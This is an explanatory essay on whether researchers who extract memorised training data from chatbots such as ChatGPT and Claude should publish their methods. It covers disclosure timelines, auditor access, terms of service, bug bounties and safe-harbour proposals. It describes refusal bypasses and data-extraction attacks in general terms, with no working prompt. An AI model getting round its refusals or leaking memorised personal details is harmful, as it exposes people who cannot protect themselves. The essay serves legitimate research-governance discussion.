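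Anthropic's withdrawal of the model is weak evidence that disclosing a flaw leads a company to fix it. Withdrawing a model stops people from extracting text from it through the app, but companies regularly retire old models, so Anthropic may have withdrawn this one for other reasons.

Two cases can't show how often disclosure works, but the kind of request involved may explain the difference between them. The 2023 bypass relied on an unusual kind of request, which a company can recognise and refuse without inconveniencing many users. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued novels without a bypass when the researchers simply asked them to. To prevent this, a company would have had to filter the output or change how the model responds to a much wider range of requests.

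The 90-day period also comes from ordinary software, where a developer can replace the faulty code, but memorised text has no equivalent piece of code to replace. A company might add an output filter in 90 days, but retraining a large model without the text would probably take longer and cost far more.

### The case for publishing

A confidential report to the company doesn't help people outside it who have decisions to make. Nasr and colleagues wanted their paper to warn developers not to use language models for privacy-sensitive applications without extreme safeguards. A hospital choosing a chatbot could not have learned about the privacy risk from OpenAI's refusal rates or the standard memorisation test, both of which could have made the model look safe.

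Publishing methods also lets other researchers find mistakes. Cooper could criticise the coverage figures in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* because the study described how it matched words and what its prompts contained.

Secrecy has drawbacks even when no company demands it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), researchers who test AI systems describe how they respond when it is unclear what they may publish. Some share their findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce and can delay public warnings. Others choose less sensitive problems to study. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these accounts leave out anyone who was deterred from such research entirely.

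### The case for restriction

People whose personal details are in the training data usually can't protect themselves. When researchers publish a flaw in ordinary software, users can install an update, but these people can't delete their details from a model, and they probably don't know the details are there.

Nasr and colleagues also shared their findings with the developers of the open models they studied, but a developer can't repair copies of published weights that other people have already downloaded. A published method may continue to work on those copies for as long as anyone keeps them.

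Both supporters and opponents of publishing the method can cite the events of August 2023. Supporters can say that other people had already found the method, so withholding it would have gained little time. Opponents can reply that those people had the method for months without knowing what it revealed, until they learned this from the paper. This reply is a good argument for delaying publication, but not for withholding the method permanently, because ChatGPT was already refusing the request when the paper explained its significance.

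The strongest case is for publishing the finding itself. A hospital needs to know that a chatbot can leak information, and roughly how much and what kind. It doesn't need a working prompt or the leaked personal data, such as phone numbers. Other researchers have more reason to see the details of the method, because they can't repeat the test without them.

### Ways to reduce the risk

Both studies used staged release, in which researchers tell the developer first and the public later. This works best when the developer can do something useful in the meantime, as OpenAI did in 2023. It achieves little for models whose weights are already public, or when the developer doesn't act before the deadline.

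Researchers can also publish the general type of method and its results, and give the working details only to the developer and a few reviewers. That should stop casual imitators, but a skilled reader may be able to work out the missing details. Withholding them also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

Leaving personal data out of a paper limits readers much less than leaving out the method. Nasr and colleagues could report what share of outputs contained contact details without naming the people concerned. Readers cannot check individual cases without that data, but most have no good reason to see it.

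With books, researchers can publish examples that are free to copy. Ahmed and colleagues released full comparisons between Claude's output and the original text only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain. Readers can judge how close those copies are without being given a copyrighted novel.

Privacy audits have no good substitute for real personal data. Even the public Enron emails contain real people's details, and because the emails are well known, they are a poor test of how well a model memorizes obscure records.

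Auditors can use planted records to test for leaks without exposing anyone's private information, because the secrets in them are made up. But if the method used to get past refusals can't target those records, it may also reveal real people's details.

### Inside access for selected auditors

Auditors who have the base model and the training data can do much of their work without developing a way around refusals that would also work on the public chatbot. The main difficulty is keeping the audit independent, since the company chooses who gets access and may want a say in what they publish.

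Anthropic is trying to deal with this. According to Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, the company announced in October that it was giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access close to that of its own risk teams. Six METR staff were joining, with company computers, office space and internal tools.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories, which Neely considers the main weakness.

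Neely's account doesn't cover privacy tests, but a privacy auditor could work under similar terms. It would then matter a great deal which categories of information were removed from the auditor's report, because removing phone numbers protects people, while removing the number of leaks would protect the company.

Other programmes give outsiders less freedom. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and commissions their work, which takes some members as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues argue that auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they audit selects them. They also report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees makes it easier to get into its programmes.

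Even auditors with inside access may need to get past refusals to test the finished chatbot. They then have to decide what to do with any real data it outputs.

### Handling the data an audit extracts

Longpre and colleagues propose rules for researchers, adapted from software security. Researchers should not intentionally access other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data, they should stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies of the data. They should also keep the details of the flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

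These rules suit a flaw that a researcher can demonstrate once. They are much harder to apply to a privacy audit that aims to measure how often a model leaks. In the 2023 ChatGPT study, 16.9% of the checked outputs contained confirmed personal information. If outputs are independent, an auditor who reads them one at a time has about a 52% chance of finding some within the first four:

1 − (1 − 0.169)⁴ ≈ 0.52

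An auditor who stopped there would know that ChatGPT leaks personal data but have almost no idea how often. Nasr and colleagues needed thousands of outputs for a reliable estimate. Anthropic's disclosure policy creates a similar difficulty. According to CyberScoop, the policy limits researchers to actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists.

An auditor and a developer could agree on an exception before the test begins. For example, they could fix the number of outputs, have software do most of the checking, and keep only the counts for each type of detail. But once the auditor deletes the text, nobody can check the labels. *FORGETMENOT* avoided this problem by using invented users, so people could label hundreds of replies without exposing a real user's details.

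Checking whether a leak is real can also spread the data further. The ChatGPT researchers checked some outputs with web searches and used a language model to find sensitive details. If an auditor sends Odile Marsh's number to an outside search engine or a hosted model, another company may have a record of it. Searching a local copy of the reference text avoids this but is likely to miss more leaks.

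### What the terms of service forbid

Outside auditors also risk losing their accounts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", "circumventing our safeguards" and attempts to compromise other people's privacy.

OpenAI's policies allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" within their limits on training other models, so it is unclear whether an auditor may give ChatGPT the opening of a web page and record how it continues. They clearly forbid getting past refusals without permission. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners case by case, and may require written terms.

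How an auditor collects replies can also matter. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid extracting data or output automatically, and its *Business terms* forbid extracting data by any method except as permitted through its programming interfaces. An auditor who uses those interfaces is therefore probably at less risk of breaking the terms than one who runs a script on the chat window, though the ban on bypasses still applies.

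Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits intentionally bypassing its guardrails without prior authorisation. It also prohibits soliciting private information, such as contact details that aren't public, without permission. An auditor who asks Claude for someone's unlisted phone number without permission could therefore break the rules without using any bypass. Penalties range from a warning to losing access. Anthropic offers some users adjusted safeguards, but the two programmes it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

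Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also forbids getting around safety filters. Google's *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the company may make exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. A university researcher could therefore argue for an exception, but would have no assurance of getting one before the test begins.

### What companies reward

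Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. These programmes usually also give permission to test, so their scope matters even to an auditor who doesn't want the money.

Under Google's (2023) rules for its AI products, extracting training data qualified for a reward only if it revealed sensitive information that wasn't public. Copyrighted text did not qualify, and neither did a bypass used only in the researcher's own session. Odile Marsh's number would not have qualified while the gardening club's page was online, but might have after the club took the page down. An auditor often can't tell whether a number qualifies before extracting it.

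According to SecurityWeek, Google's later programme also excludes bypasses because the company considers a reward programme the wrong format for problems with a model's content. Google still wants users to report bypasses through its products. The programme does cover attacks that leak sensitive information.

OpenAI (2026) launched a separate bounty for safety problems in March. It covers attacks that trick an AI agent into leaking a user's data, but excludes bypasses of refusals. OpenAI may consider other flaws if they directly harm users and the company can take specific steps to fix them. Memorised personal data could meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet because memorised text is difficult to remove.

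OpenAI's policy for assigning entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities also excludes refusal bypasses. Each flaw in the catalogue has a permanent number, so customers can check whether a product has a known problem. A company that buys access to an OpenAI chatbot cannot look up a bypass that reveals training data in this way.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour, meaning a promise to protect researchers who follow agreed rules. Companies would agree not to sue over good-faith research (the legal part) or suspend accounts for it (the technical part). Researchers would need both protections, because someone safe from a lawsuit could still lose access to the model.

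The researchers already knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing work. It gave no refunds, and the cost quickly reached hundreds of dollars.

Lawsuits are a less common risk, but US law gives companies some grounds for them. Companies can sue over unauthorised access to a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and over getting around technical protections on copyrighted works under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI has argued in court that the New York Times's tests of OpenAI's models amounted to hacking.

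Longpre and colleagues argue that protection under a safe harbour would depend on what people did, which someone could review afterwards, so malicious users could not get it just by claiming to be researchers. A person who extracted phone numbers and sold them would have broken the rules and would not be protected. The company also should not be the only judge of good faith, which Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed it to be at the time.

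One proposal is for universities or nonprofits to decide in advance which researchers get access, by vouching for them and taking responsibility for misuse. Companies that don't want to hand over this decision could instead give anyone whose account they suspend a transparent way to appeal.

Over 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of the seven developers examined offered comprehensive protection. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope unclear.

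In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some restrictions in their terms, and to support researchers against third-party claims over authorised work. Adoption is voluntary, and the protection covers only systems the organisation owns or controls.

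None of this prevents criminal charges. Under a US Justice Department policy adopted in 2022, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Longpre and colleagues think guaranteeing protection from criminal charges may require legislation.

A safe harbour also doesn't determine an auditor's obligations to the people in the data. OpenAI can waive its own right to sue, but not Odile Marsh's rights over her phone number. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* suggests that clear authorisation may help distinguish security research from a data breach under many privacy laws. Such authorisation could help an auditor who finds Marsh's number and promptly deletes it, but it would be a weak defence for one who publishes it.
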